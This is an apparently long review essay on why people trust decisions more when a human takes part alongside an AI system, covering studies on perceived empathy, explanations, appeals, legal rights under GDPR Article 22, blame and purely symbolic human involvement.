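Bigman and Gray come closer to testing this. They ran nine studies with American and Canadian Mechanical Turk workers on decisions such as whether to parole a prisoner, operate on an injured child or fire a missile at a terrorist. In most of the studies, participants read that either a human or a machine would decide, and rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale. For parole, a committee of humans scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80. Participants also rated the committee higher on agency, the capacity to think (3.88 against 2.73), and by a much wider margin on experience, the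 capacity to feel (3.70 against 1.20).

Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to see how much of the objection to machines runs through each belief. The table shows the indirect effects in points on the five-point scale. (They are twice the published coefficients, because Bigman and Gray coded the human as −1 and the machine as 1.)

| Decision | Did the description say that the machine lacks compassion? | Through agency | Through experience |
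|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | No | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Surgery, child recovers | No | 0.66 | 0.36 (could be chance) |
| Missile strike, children die | No | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Missile strike, children die | Yes | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Missile strike, good or bad outcome | Yes | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Surgery, child dies | Yes | 0.46 | 0.74 |

In the last three rows, participants had read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had plenty of it. In those rows, the machine's lack of feeling seems to explain more of the objection than its limited ability to think (agency). Without that prompt, agency explains far more for parole, the two explain similar amounts for the missile strike, and only agency has a clear effect for the successful operation. So people may object to a decision-maker's lack of feeling mainly when somebody draws their attention to it. But the outcomes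 also differ between the rows, and the deaths of children may make people think about compassion without any prompt.

The analysis also can't separate the two beliefs very well. Nearly everyone gave the machines the lowest possible rating for experience, so believing that something couldn't feel was almost the same as believing it was a machine. The last column could therefore also reflect other reasons for disliking machines.

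Bigman and Gray tried to change the belief directly. Participants listened to a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but participants did not clearly find it more permissible for the computer to decide about the surgery (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect people found a machine with feelings eerie, which would have cancelled out any benefit. The test was rather weak, because even the expressive computer scored below 2 out of 5 for experience, and a human doctor scores about 4.

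A human's involvement had a much larger effect. When 100 people chose who should decide about the operation, 64 wanted a doctor with advice from the machine, 32 wanted a doctor alone, and 4 wanted the machine. But a doctor adds more than a capacity to feel, so these choices don't show that people wanted empathy.

People will also choose a machine over a human who can feel if the machine is skilled enough. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the machine over the doctor. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% did. Participants who read about only one decision-maker hardly reacted to its success rate, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

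There is even less evidence that empathy matters in less dramatic decisions. In the holiday rental experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, perceived benevolence didn't predict fairness once ability and integrity were taken into account. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people don't particularly avoid AI for emotional decisions if it seems more capable than humans. A direct test for loans would keep the officer's power and the refusal the same, and vary only whether the officer seems to care about the applicant. Applicants might well feel a caring officer had treated them with more respect but still think the refusal was wrong.

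## Do people assume a human could explain the decision?

People who are denied a loan usually want to know why, even if the loan officer was kind. One reason they may trust a decision more when a human takes part in it is that they expect that person to be able to explain it.

A patient at BetterTogether has a doctor to ask, unlike a patient at AutoMedica. The BetterTogether patient might therefore assume that the doctor understands DocBot's plan and could explain why they are getting these drugs.

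Each step can fail. The doctor may not understand the plan, since even doctors who use medical AI systems often can't explain how they work, according to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. She can still explain why the drugs suit the illness, which is useful to know, but that may not be why DocBot chose them. She may also be too busy to answer, or the patient too shy to ask.

The patient may feel reassured without asking for an explanation. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel they understand it, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The explanations in that research didn't come from a doctor, but a doctor down the hall could plausibly have the same effect.

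### Measuring an illusion of understanding

People tend to think they can explain how things work in more depth than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday things such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. After they also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

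*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. They can easily make the same mistake about other people's jobs. Patients know that a radiologist spots disease on scans, but few could say what she looks for.

In the standard test, people rate their understanding of a process, try to explain it, and rate their understanding again. The drop between the two ratings measures the illusion of understanding. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Failing at one explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so a drop in how well people think they understand doctors' decisions would prove little by itself. Comparing doctors with algorithms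 is more informative, because general modesty should lower the ratings for both.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand than an algorithm

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) made this comparison in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, which reports five experiments with 2,699 people. In the experiment that tested for the illusion, participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and went through the three steps. Their ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, according to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020). People already knew that they didn't understand the algorithm, but they only realized that they didn't understand the dermatologist when they tried to explain what she does.

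Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same pattern in courts, hiring and radiology. Each of their first three experiments had about 400 participants from Mechanical Turk. Some rated their understanding straight away, and others had to explain the process first. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand").

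| Decision | Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Explained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a prisoner reoffend? | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Is this applicant's video interview good? | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does this scan show arthritis? | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding straight away rated it 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for the human than for the algorithm. Among those who had to explain first, the gap was only 0.2 to 0.8 points. This may be partly because the algorithms' ratings started lower and had less room to fall. But the two groups were different people, so nobody was backing down from an earlier answer. The gap remained largest for the recruiter, perhaps because most people do know something about judging how a person comes across.

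Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly from projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human would make it in much the same way. They are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm.

To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are pretty good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group felt they understood a judge better than the second did (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups hardly differed in how well they felt they understood an algorithm (3.96 against 3.99). In another experiment, writing about how they differ from a radiologist lowered participants' average rating of how well they understood one from 4.17 to 3.25. Writing about how they differ from an algorithm had no clear effect on how well they felt they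 understood it. These results are fairly convincing because the researchers changed how people saw themselves rather than relying on mediation analysis.

Projection could also make people trust a human less. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone inclined to favour applicants of their own gender may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust an algorithm more.

### How much trust comes from feeling that we understand?

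The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describe a further experiment that linked the illusion to trust. The researchers asked 300 people to imagine that they had applied for a job and failed a video screening. Some read that a recruiter had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had. On a seven-point scale, trust in the decision averaged 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. People also felt that they understood the recruiter better (5.61 against 4.09). A mediation analysis attributed 0.44 of the 1.18-point difference in trust, a little over a third, to this feeling of understanding.

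A third group first wrote about how they differ from a recruiter. Their sense of understanding the recruiter fell to 4.58 and their trust to 3.63. So feeling that they understand a recruiter seems to raise people's trust, although the exercise may also have made the recruiter less likeable. But this group felt they understood the recruiter only half a point better than others felt they understood the algorithm, and still trusted the recruiter 0.75 points more, so most of the trust in the recruiter must have come from something else.

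People also demand a bit less explanation from humans than from algorithms. In three more experiments in the supplement, participants rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain which information it used and how it weighed that information. The averages were 5.17 for a judge versus 5.79 for an algorithm, 4.73 for a recruiter versus 5.66, and 5.43 for a radiologist versus 5.77. All of these are above the midpoint of the scale, so people still want humans to explain their decisions, even if they feel they understand them.

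None of these experiments included a human working with an AI. If patients picture a doctor's work by imagining how they would do it themselves, they may feel that they understand decisions at BetterTogether even when the doctor only passes on DocBot's plan. This seems likely, but to test it, researchers would have to pair the algorithm with a doctor and measure whether people feel they understand the decisions better.

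### Can a reason replace a signature?

If people prefer a human partly because they assume the human has understandable reasons, explaining a machine's reasons should reduce that preference. Cadario and colleagues found some support for this. After seeing a diagram of how moles are checked for asymmetry, border, colour and diameter, people felt they understood the algorithm better and were more willing to use it. The researchers also found that brief explanations of how the algorithm works made Google adverts for a skin cancer app more effective.

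*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a discussion paper from a Max Planck Institute, compared several kinds of reasons for a decision. The 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. They read official letters about an asylum seeker who wants to move closer to his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a graduate applying for a master's programme. Some participants read letters signed by a human, while the others read unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

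The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the city had no place to offer, and the mother received one of these:

- No reason: only the refusal.
- An empty reason: the city allocates places according to the applicable regulations.
- A general rule: allocation depends on how much room the chosen daycare centres have, so that children get care close to home when they need it.
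- A counterfactual reason, which says what would have changed the outcome: the general rule, and a statement that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- A causal reason: the general rule, and a statement that the centres she chose have no free places.

Participants rated how fair the outcome and the applicant's treatment were from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each reason raised the fairness rating and how much higher the signed letter still scored than the automated one. The estimates cover all three cases and adjust for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

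| Reason in the letter | Gain if a human signed | Gain if automated | Lead of the signed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

Reasons about the individual case cut the signed letter's lead over the automated one by about two thirds. On average, people even thought an automated letter with a causal reason was fairer than a signed letter with only a general rule, an empty reason or no reason. In these cases, the human seems to have served largely as a substitute for an explanation.

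The university letters support this interpretation. When a human had signed the letter, an empty reference to the regulations seemed as fair as reasons about the applicant's own case. When the decision was automated, reasons about the applicant's case seemed fairer. Participants may have assumed that an official who mentions the regulations has applied them properly to the applicant, but wanted evidence of this from a machine.

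Explaining only the city's general rule for allocating places hardly narrowed the gap, though. The individual reasons may have worked because they showed that the system had assessed this mother's own application, which would also ease the worry about uniqueness neglect. If so, people took the signature as a sign of personal attention as much as a sign that someone could explain the decision.

Other experiments also suggest that explaining how the AI works isn't enough to raise trust. Explanations made no difference in the allocation experiment by Esch and colleagues. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, they improved informational fairness, which is a narrower effect than greater trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how to communicate the risks of using language models for health information, found that a mechanistic explanation had no clear effect on trust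 in the models. That comparison is weak, because a message about risks may not be meant to raise trust.

Whether individual reasons fully closed the gap depended on the case. For university admission, the signed letter was less than 0.1 points ahead, a negligible difference. For daycare, it stayed 0.26 points ahead with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one. For the asylum seeker, its lead of about 0.2 points could be due to chance, but it is as large as the average over all three cases, so we can't conclude that the gap had closed. Parents may care more about having a human involved when the decision is about a small child, but the cases differ in too many ways to tell.

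Participants in this experiment saw only the official's signature on a letter. They weren't told that the official had thought hard about the case, and they had never met the person they would have to imagine talking to. A printed reason may be a good substitute for a signature, but it may not replace a doctor who sits down with a patient. The criteria were also clear, since a full daycare centre is a simple fact, whereas a recruiter who rejects an applicant has to defend a judgement. That difference could be why the feeling of understanding accounted for only about a third of the extra trust in the recruiter, though the two studies measured different things.

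### Convincing explanations from language models

Language models can now explain every decision individually, which makes it easy to replace the reasons people expect from a human. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of what had driven a model's predictions, for example about credit risk or heart attacks. Everyone saw the charts both with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised people's sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. In a mediation analysis, the greater sense of understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust.

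But nobody tested whether participants had understood the charts. The texts also did more than explain. The one about faulty circuit boards said that such charts had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%, and that the tool supports rather than replaces human judgement. Either statement could raise trust by itself.

Ideally, an explanation should raise people's trust in an AI only when the AI is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and mathematics problems too hard for the participants to solve. Half of the AI's answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly. They accepted 57% of the answers when they saw only the answer, and 66% when the AI also argued for it.

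Their judgement improved much less than their willingness to agree. They judged 54% of the answers correctly without the argument and 58% with it, while guessing would give 50%. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer left acceptance at 57%, and people were right 60% of the time. These differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. The problems weren't decisions about the participants, but someone who reads a well-written refusal from a bank is in a similar position, because they usually can't check the reasoning either.

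Such explanations also make it easy for the doctor at BetterTogether to answer questions, since she can ask DocBot why it chose a drug and repeat what it writes. But Palod and colleagues warn that the reasons a language model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. The patient could get a clear and convincing explanation from a doctor who understands the plan no better than before she asked.

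## Do people expect to be able to challenge a human or hold one responsible?

An explanation can also reveal that a decision is wrong. Suppose DocBot chose a drug assuming the patient has healthy kidneys, but she knows hers are damaged. At BetterTogether she can tell the doctor, while at AutoMedica she may not know whom to tell or whether telling them would change the plan. And if the drug harms her, she may want someone to answer for it. So people might trust a decision more when a human is involved because they expect to be able to argue with that human beforehand or blame them afterwards.

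### Being heard and getting a different result

Psychologists use "voice" to mean the chance to give one's side of the story before or after a decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) summarises two explanations of why people value it. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people value voice because it gives them some control over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that voice also shows people that the decision-maker respects them and takes them seriously.

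Older experiments suggest that respect plays some role. Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. Lind and two colleagues found in 1990 that people considered a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. Gerald Leventhal listed several standards of procedural fairness in 1980, and being able to correct a decision was only one of them, so somebody can lose an appeal and still think the procedure was fair.

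The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If people only want influence, a machine that accepts new evidence and revises its decision should satisfy them. If they want respect, they may need a person to listen, and that person could reassure them without changing the decision.

### Do people want a human more when an AI makes more mistakes?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested whether people value a right of appeal only because it can correct mistakes. If so, they should value it more when there are more mistakes. If they value it as a sign of respect, the number of mistakes shouldn't matter.

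In 2026, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who decided, what rejected applicants could do about the decision, and whether 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected. The table shows how many percentage points each difference added to or subtracted from the probability that people would choose a system.

| Change in the system | Effect |
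|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | +6.8 |

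Having a human decide mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The effect was far larger than in Horvath and colleagues' permit experiment, perhaps because people care more about who decides on a job than on a parking permit. The wording probably matters too, since "AI decides alone" sounds much bleaker than a percentage share of the decision.

Job seekers valued the appeal about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 5 points as negligible, and the result met even a stricter limit of 3 points. If people expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would cut the wrongful rejection rate from 30% to 15% in a bad system but only from 10% to 5% in a good one. Judging by how much people valued accuracy, the appeal should then have been worth about 14 points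 more in the bad system. The result is consistent with people only wanting to correct errors if they thought appeals reverse no more than about one wrongful rejection in ten.

They may have thought so, since the description didn't mention how well the appeal worked. People may also trust an appeal less as the employer's system makes more mistakes.

People didn't value a human decider more as mistakes increased, either. The human's lead over AI alone was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. People also wanted a human almost as much when the AI screened applicants first, even though this human never sees the applicants the AI rejected and so can't reverse those rejections. Taken at face value, these results mean that job seekers want a human mostly for reasons other than catching errors.

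Another possible explanation is that participants, who compared two columns of six features, simply counted the attractive ones without thinking about how the features work together. One result suggests this. Applicants who can ask for a human evaluation from the start don't lose much if the AI decides by default, so this option should have made participants care less about having a human decider, but it made no difference. Perhaps participants worried that employers would look down on applicants who asked, but it seems more likely that they judged each feature separately. If so, the experiment shows which features people like, but not why.

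A right to have a human review a rejection didn't reduce people's preference for a human decider. If anything, people valued the two slightly more together than separately, though this depended on the statistical model. The lack of a reduction would be strong evidence that a human decider offers more than a chance to object, but the same caution applies here.

People who prefer a human may still be willing to deal with an AI. On a five-point scale, participants' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. An employer therefore can't conclude from a large number of applications that applicants trust the system.

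### Why people want a human reviewer

People can also accept an AI making the first decision and still want a human to review it. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that people want this review because they want control over the process to improve their chance of a good outcome, and they think a human is easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Interacting with the reviewer was important because it let people influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

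The link with desire for control is only a correlation, so it could be due to some other trait, such as distrust of technology. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies a drawback to human review. A reviewer who is easy to influence will reverse some right decisions as well as wrong ones. People who argue well will benefit most, just as Riley benefited because his manager knew about his mother's appointment.

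*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons et al., 2022), a study cited by Wang and colleagues, found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who the reviewer was. Someone who needs the money this month may prefer a quick answer from an algorithm to a careful one from a human months later.

Holiday landlords gave more detailed reasons in the 2023 interviews about AI that detects illegal rentals. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, showed them a letter from their city warning them about an illegal rental. The letter mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

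Most didn't mind the city using AI to find such rentals, but they wanted a human to review their objection. They thought an AI couldn't change its result, while a human could answer unusual questions and handle unclear cases. The first belief may be out of date, since current language models can read new evidence and reconsider. Some of their other wishes are harder for a machine to meet. One person wanted "to be heard before being given a warning", and another dreaded a "nameless bureaucrat" with no interest in the case. People who imagine receiving such a letter seem to want both influence over the decision and respect.

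A human reviewer alone wouldn't have satisfied the participants, who also needed specifics to argue about, such as the rule they had supposedly broken. The researchers' information sheet showed, for example, that the property's street code had added 3.87 to its risk score. One person replied, "Don't give me these numbers." Those who imagined that they had never rented out their home were in the worst position, because they would have to prove that they hadn't. Some of them started to question the AI system itself, which no one did in the other situations, and they thought that such a challenge would work better if many people joined it.

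*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", which means changing something about oneself to get a better decision. When the mother in Henning and Langenbach's experiment learned that she could have had a daycare place further away, she could use that information for recourse by applying again with different choices. It did not help her show that the refusal was wrong. A reason can therefore make a decision seem fairer without making it easier to challenge.

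Many of the landlords wanted another human involved, an independent third party on their side with legal and technical knowledge, because the reviewer works for the city and knows much more than they do. A doctor who reviews DocBot's plans for the hospital might not count as being on the patient's side.

### When an appeal doesn't help

Evidence from social media suggests that people don't always find a decision fairer if they can appeal it. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways to appeal content moderation decisions, such as account suspensions, and found that none made the decision seem fairer. *AppealMod* (2023), a study of how volunteer moderators handle appeals, points out that the 2020 study used hypothetical situations and that participants couldn't change the outcome, whatever they wrote. Many participants asked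 for a human to review their case.

This is hard to reconcile with the older finding that people value being heard even when it changes nothing. Perhaps people who write to a platform don't feel heard unless somebody answers. The older experiments also don't prove that every way of letting people speak helps, and a failed appeal may leave people thinking nobody read it.

The result also seems to conflict with the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which a right of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and with the choices of the job seekers. But nobody in those two experiments had appealed and lost. The promise of an appeal may raise people's opinion of a procedure until they appeal and lose. If a human's presence works the same way, a patient might trust BetterTogether because she could object to a doctor, and stop trusting it after the doctor dismisses her objection and follows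 DocBot's plan.

However, people who haven't lost anything may underestimate how much they would want an appeal. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found fair procedures matter most to people with bad outcomes. Someone who has just been rejected might value a human review more than the job seekers in the experiment did.

### A human in charge or control for oneself?

An appeal gives people some influence over a decision somebody else makes, but they might prefer to make the final decision themselves. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* separates direct control, where users can adjust what an AI recommends, from third-party control, where a human supervisor approves its output. Some people may want a human supervisor only because nobody offers them direct control.

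People don't seem to need much control over an algorithm to be willing to use it. In 2018 research by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors, which Wang and colleagues also review, people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes three experiments, with about 210 people each, on how people weigh control against better results. Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The expert and the algorithm each either gave advice and left the final decision to the participant, or decided without asking. The expert and the algorithm also differed in how good their decisions would be.

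In the first experiment, participants imagined investing part of their income at an expected profit of 3% or 21%. Profit explained 20% to 26% of the variation in their preferences, and control explained only 1% to 2%. In the second, participants had a real pound to invest, and control made no detectable difference. Participants showed no clear overall preference for the human in either experiment.

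The third experiment was about finding a date, with matches that were 75% or 95% accurate. Control explained 13% to 15% of the variation and accuracy 8% to 10%. Participants preferred the algorithm when only it left them the final say (an average of 5.55), and the human when only the human did (2.22). They leaned slightly towards the human when both offered the same control (about 3.1).

So people would rather get a date from an algorithm they can overrule than from a human they can't. This suggests that some of the preference for humans in other studies comes from an assumption about control. When a vignette mentions a doctor or a loan officer but doesn't say what the decision subject can do, people may assume they could talk to that person. Schaap and colleagues told people how much control each option offered, so they didn't have to assume, and most of the preference for humans went away.

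However, their participants were customers choosing a service. A defendant can't have the final say over his own sentence, and a job applicant can't hire herself, so influence over a human may be the only control they have. The second experiment also can't show that people would let an algorithm invest their savings, because participants risked little by giving up control over a pound.

### What the law offers

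European law separates the right to be heard from the right to contest the result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts machine decisions that significantly affect a person and involve no real human input. It allows some of them, for instance if the person consents. Article 22(3) then lets the person express a view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, counts explanations as part of the right to contest, along with human intervention and appeals.

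Official guidance on the GDPR requires the human's involvement to be more than a token gesture. The human needs the competence and authority to change the decision. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces.

If the employee really does decide, though, the decision is no longer solely automated, and a rejected applicant can't use Article 22 to demand a human review. The applicant may then have a clearer legal right to challenge a bank that leaves its decisions to a machine than one where an employee decides. Most people would probably guess the opposite. Those who trust the second bank more because they expect to be able to challenge its decisions are relying on the employee's goodwill or on other laws.

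It is also unclear what a company has to do when somebody contests a decision. According to an article by Lyons and co-authors in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, the guidance suggests an internal review after the decision. The article quotes Margot Kaminski, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop* and doubts that a company will give people a fair review if its interests differ from theirs.

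*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, a "credible second look". People would get a prompt review by a separate unit with full access to the record, and could go to an outside body such as an ombudsman or tribunal if they were still unhappy. The proposal does not require a human to make the first decision. If people mainly want a fair chance to object, AutoMedica could offer them a better one than BetterTogether does.

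Some laws offer much less. Wang and colleagues note that New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but not to provide one. The city also requires a bias audit. Participants interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, listed auditing among the ways to contest AI, alongside appeals, control, rectification and court action. But job seekers in the hiring experiment valued an audit least of all the features, presumably because an audit can make a system fairer to everyone without giving a rejected applicant a way to object.

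### Somebody to blame

A patient may also trust a doctor because the doctor, unlike DocBot, has a licence to lose. If she could lose it over a bad plan, she has good reason to check DocBot's work carefully. On this view, a human's presence can reassure even a patient who never intends to complain.

There isn't much evidence that people trust decisions with a human in them because they expect to be able to challenge that person or hold them responsible. Wang and colleagues mention distrust of unaccountable systems as one possible reason for their results, but concern for dignity or standing would fit the results just as well. Henning and Langenbach's experiment with official letters provides an indirect test. A signature shows people whom to hold responsible, which might be why participants found signed letters fairer than automated ones. But giving specific reasons removed most of that advantage,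 even though reasons don't show people whom to blame. Unless people stop looking for someone to blame once they hear a good reason, accountability can explain only a small part of the signature's effect.

The landlords also talked about responsibility, but mostly the city's. They agreed that it wasn't their job to correct the AI's mistakes. One wanted employees to challenge the AI "before they send you the letter", and another thought City Hall should take responsibility even if an outside company had built the system. This makes sense for citizens, who would find it hard to learn who trained the model or chose the data. It also suggests that people may not need an individual official to blame, as long as an organisation accepts responsibility.

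Blaming the nearest human can be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. BetterTogether's doctor would be in this position if she had two minutes to approve each plan and no way to find out why DocBot chose a drug. If the drug then harmed a patient, her signature on the plan would protect the hospital and the company that makes DocBot.

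In this case, the patient would be right that the doctor takes the blame if something goes wrong, but that doesn't make the plan safer. Fear of blame can make a doctor more careful only about things she has the time and authority to change. That fear could even make the plan worse, because a doctor who expects trouble for overruling DocBot may find it safer for herself to agree.

Laws that require human oversight can create more such positions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that human oversight has become central to efforts around the world to regulate how governments use algorithms. The public can see from such a requirement that somebody is responsible, and can easily take that to mean that somebody is in control.

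An organisation can accept responsibility without putting a doctor or official in this position. A few of the landlords wanted compensation for the time they would lose by contesting a false accusation. AutoMedica could promise to compensate patients for DocBot's mistakes, which would give it a financial reason to prevent them. A vignette experiment could test whether patients find that promise as reassuring as a doctor's signature.

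## Can a purely symbolic human make an AI decision feel familiar?

A doctor who has no say over DocBot's plan can't correct it and can't fairly be blamed for it. Patients may still like seeing her because they are used to hearing from a doctor what treatment they will get. In-Mind suggests that even a purely symbolic human can make an AI decision feel more familiar, and compares this to a phone that shows a picture of a credit card when its owner pays by phone. If that is right, some of people's trust in BetterTogether doesn't depend on what they expect the doctor to do.

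### Being in the loop and appearing to be in it

The idea comes from legal scholarship. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether it matters if a human appears to be in the loop, regardless of whether one really is. They count a human as in the loop only if that person has meaningful influence. A human may or may not appear to be in the loop, and may or may not really be in it, which gives four possibilities.

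| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of an imaging system | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a refusal but can't change it |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a delivery robot seems to steer itself, but workers in another country send it directions every few seconds | Full automation: an openly random lottery |

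Brennan-Marquez and colleagues admit that the table simplifies both questions by giving them yes-or-no answers. People may notice that a human is involved but misjudge what that human does, which is probably the more common mistake at hospitals like BetterTogether.

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make bookings, and gave it pauses and "mm-hmm"s so that it would sound like a person. Google later admitted that a human had started about 25% of the calls and had stepped in during about 15% of the others. The same system could therefore lead a hairdresser who answered the phone to mistake a machine for a human, and the customer who requested the booking to mistake a human for a machine.

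### The shutter sound and the clerk

The word "skeuomorphic" comes from design. A skeuomorph is a once-functional feature that designers keep as an ornament because people know it from an older version of the product. For example, phone cameras click when they take a picture, although they have no mechanical shutter. The click still has a social use, since people nearby can hear that somebody has taken a photo.

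Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think a human's role can become purely symbolic. In their example, a driver in Connecticut tries to register a car with a digital insurance card. The clerk says the card must be on paper, with no exceptions. Because a person delivers the refusal, the driver may think a good argument or an emotional appeal could change it, but the clerk has no authority to bend the rule. This example involves a fixed rule, not an AI, but an AI that decides benefit claims could leave a clerk in the same position.

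The comparison with the camera makes the clerk seem more harmless than she is. A photographer's belief that the phone has a real shutter doesn't matter much, because the picture comes out the same. The driver who misunderstands the clerk's role may waste an afternoon arguing with her and may not look for somebody who could help.

### Why keep a human who can't change anything?

One reason to include a symbolic human is that people find the system easier to use. A patient may not know what to do with a treatment plan on a screen but does know how to talk to a doctor. A human can also help people through a transition. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the legend of an American cake mix that sold poorly when bakers only had to add water, and caught on after the company changed the recipe to require fresh eggs. The story may not be true. If the human is there only to help people get used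 to the machine, this reason no longer applies once they have.

Dignity could justify keeping the human for longer. Many people think a patient should hear very bad news from a person, even if they don't object to a machine making the prognosis. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider a care robot that seems human to the elderly people it looks after. If those people benefit from feeling that somebody cares for them, the appearance of a human could be worth keeping permanently.

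Their example of bad news is harder to interpret than it looks. In a case reported in March 2019, a doctor on a robot's video screen told a patient that he did not have long to live. The family was upset, and Catherine Quintana told USA Today that giving such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". The doctor was real and visible, which counts as manifest humanity in the table, but the family still felt that a machine had told them.

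A doctor's face and voice were apparently not enough, which counts against the idea that any visible human will make a process feel human. The case better supports having someone at the bedside. But a nurse who sits with a dying man for a while and answers his questions is hardly symbolic, because she is doing a real job, even if it has no influence on the prognosis.

### Deception and false hope

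The main objection to a symbolic human is that people may think she can influence the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare some designs of this kind to unconnected buttons at pedestrian crossings, which give people a false sense of control. People may also tell a machine more if it seems human.

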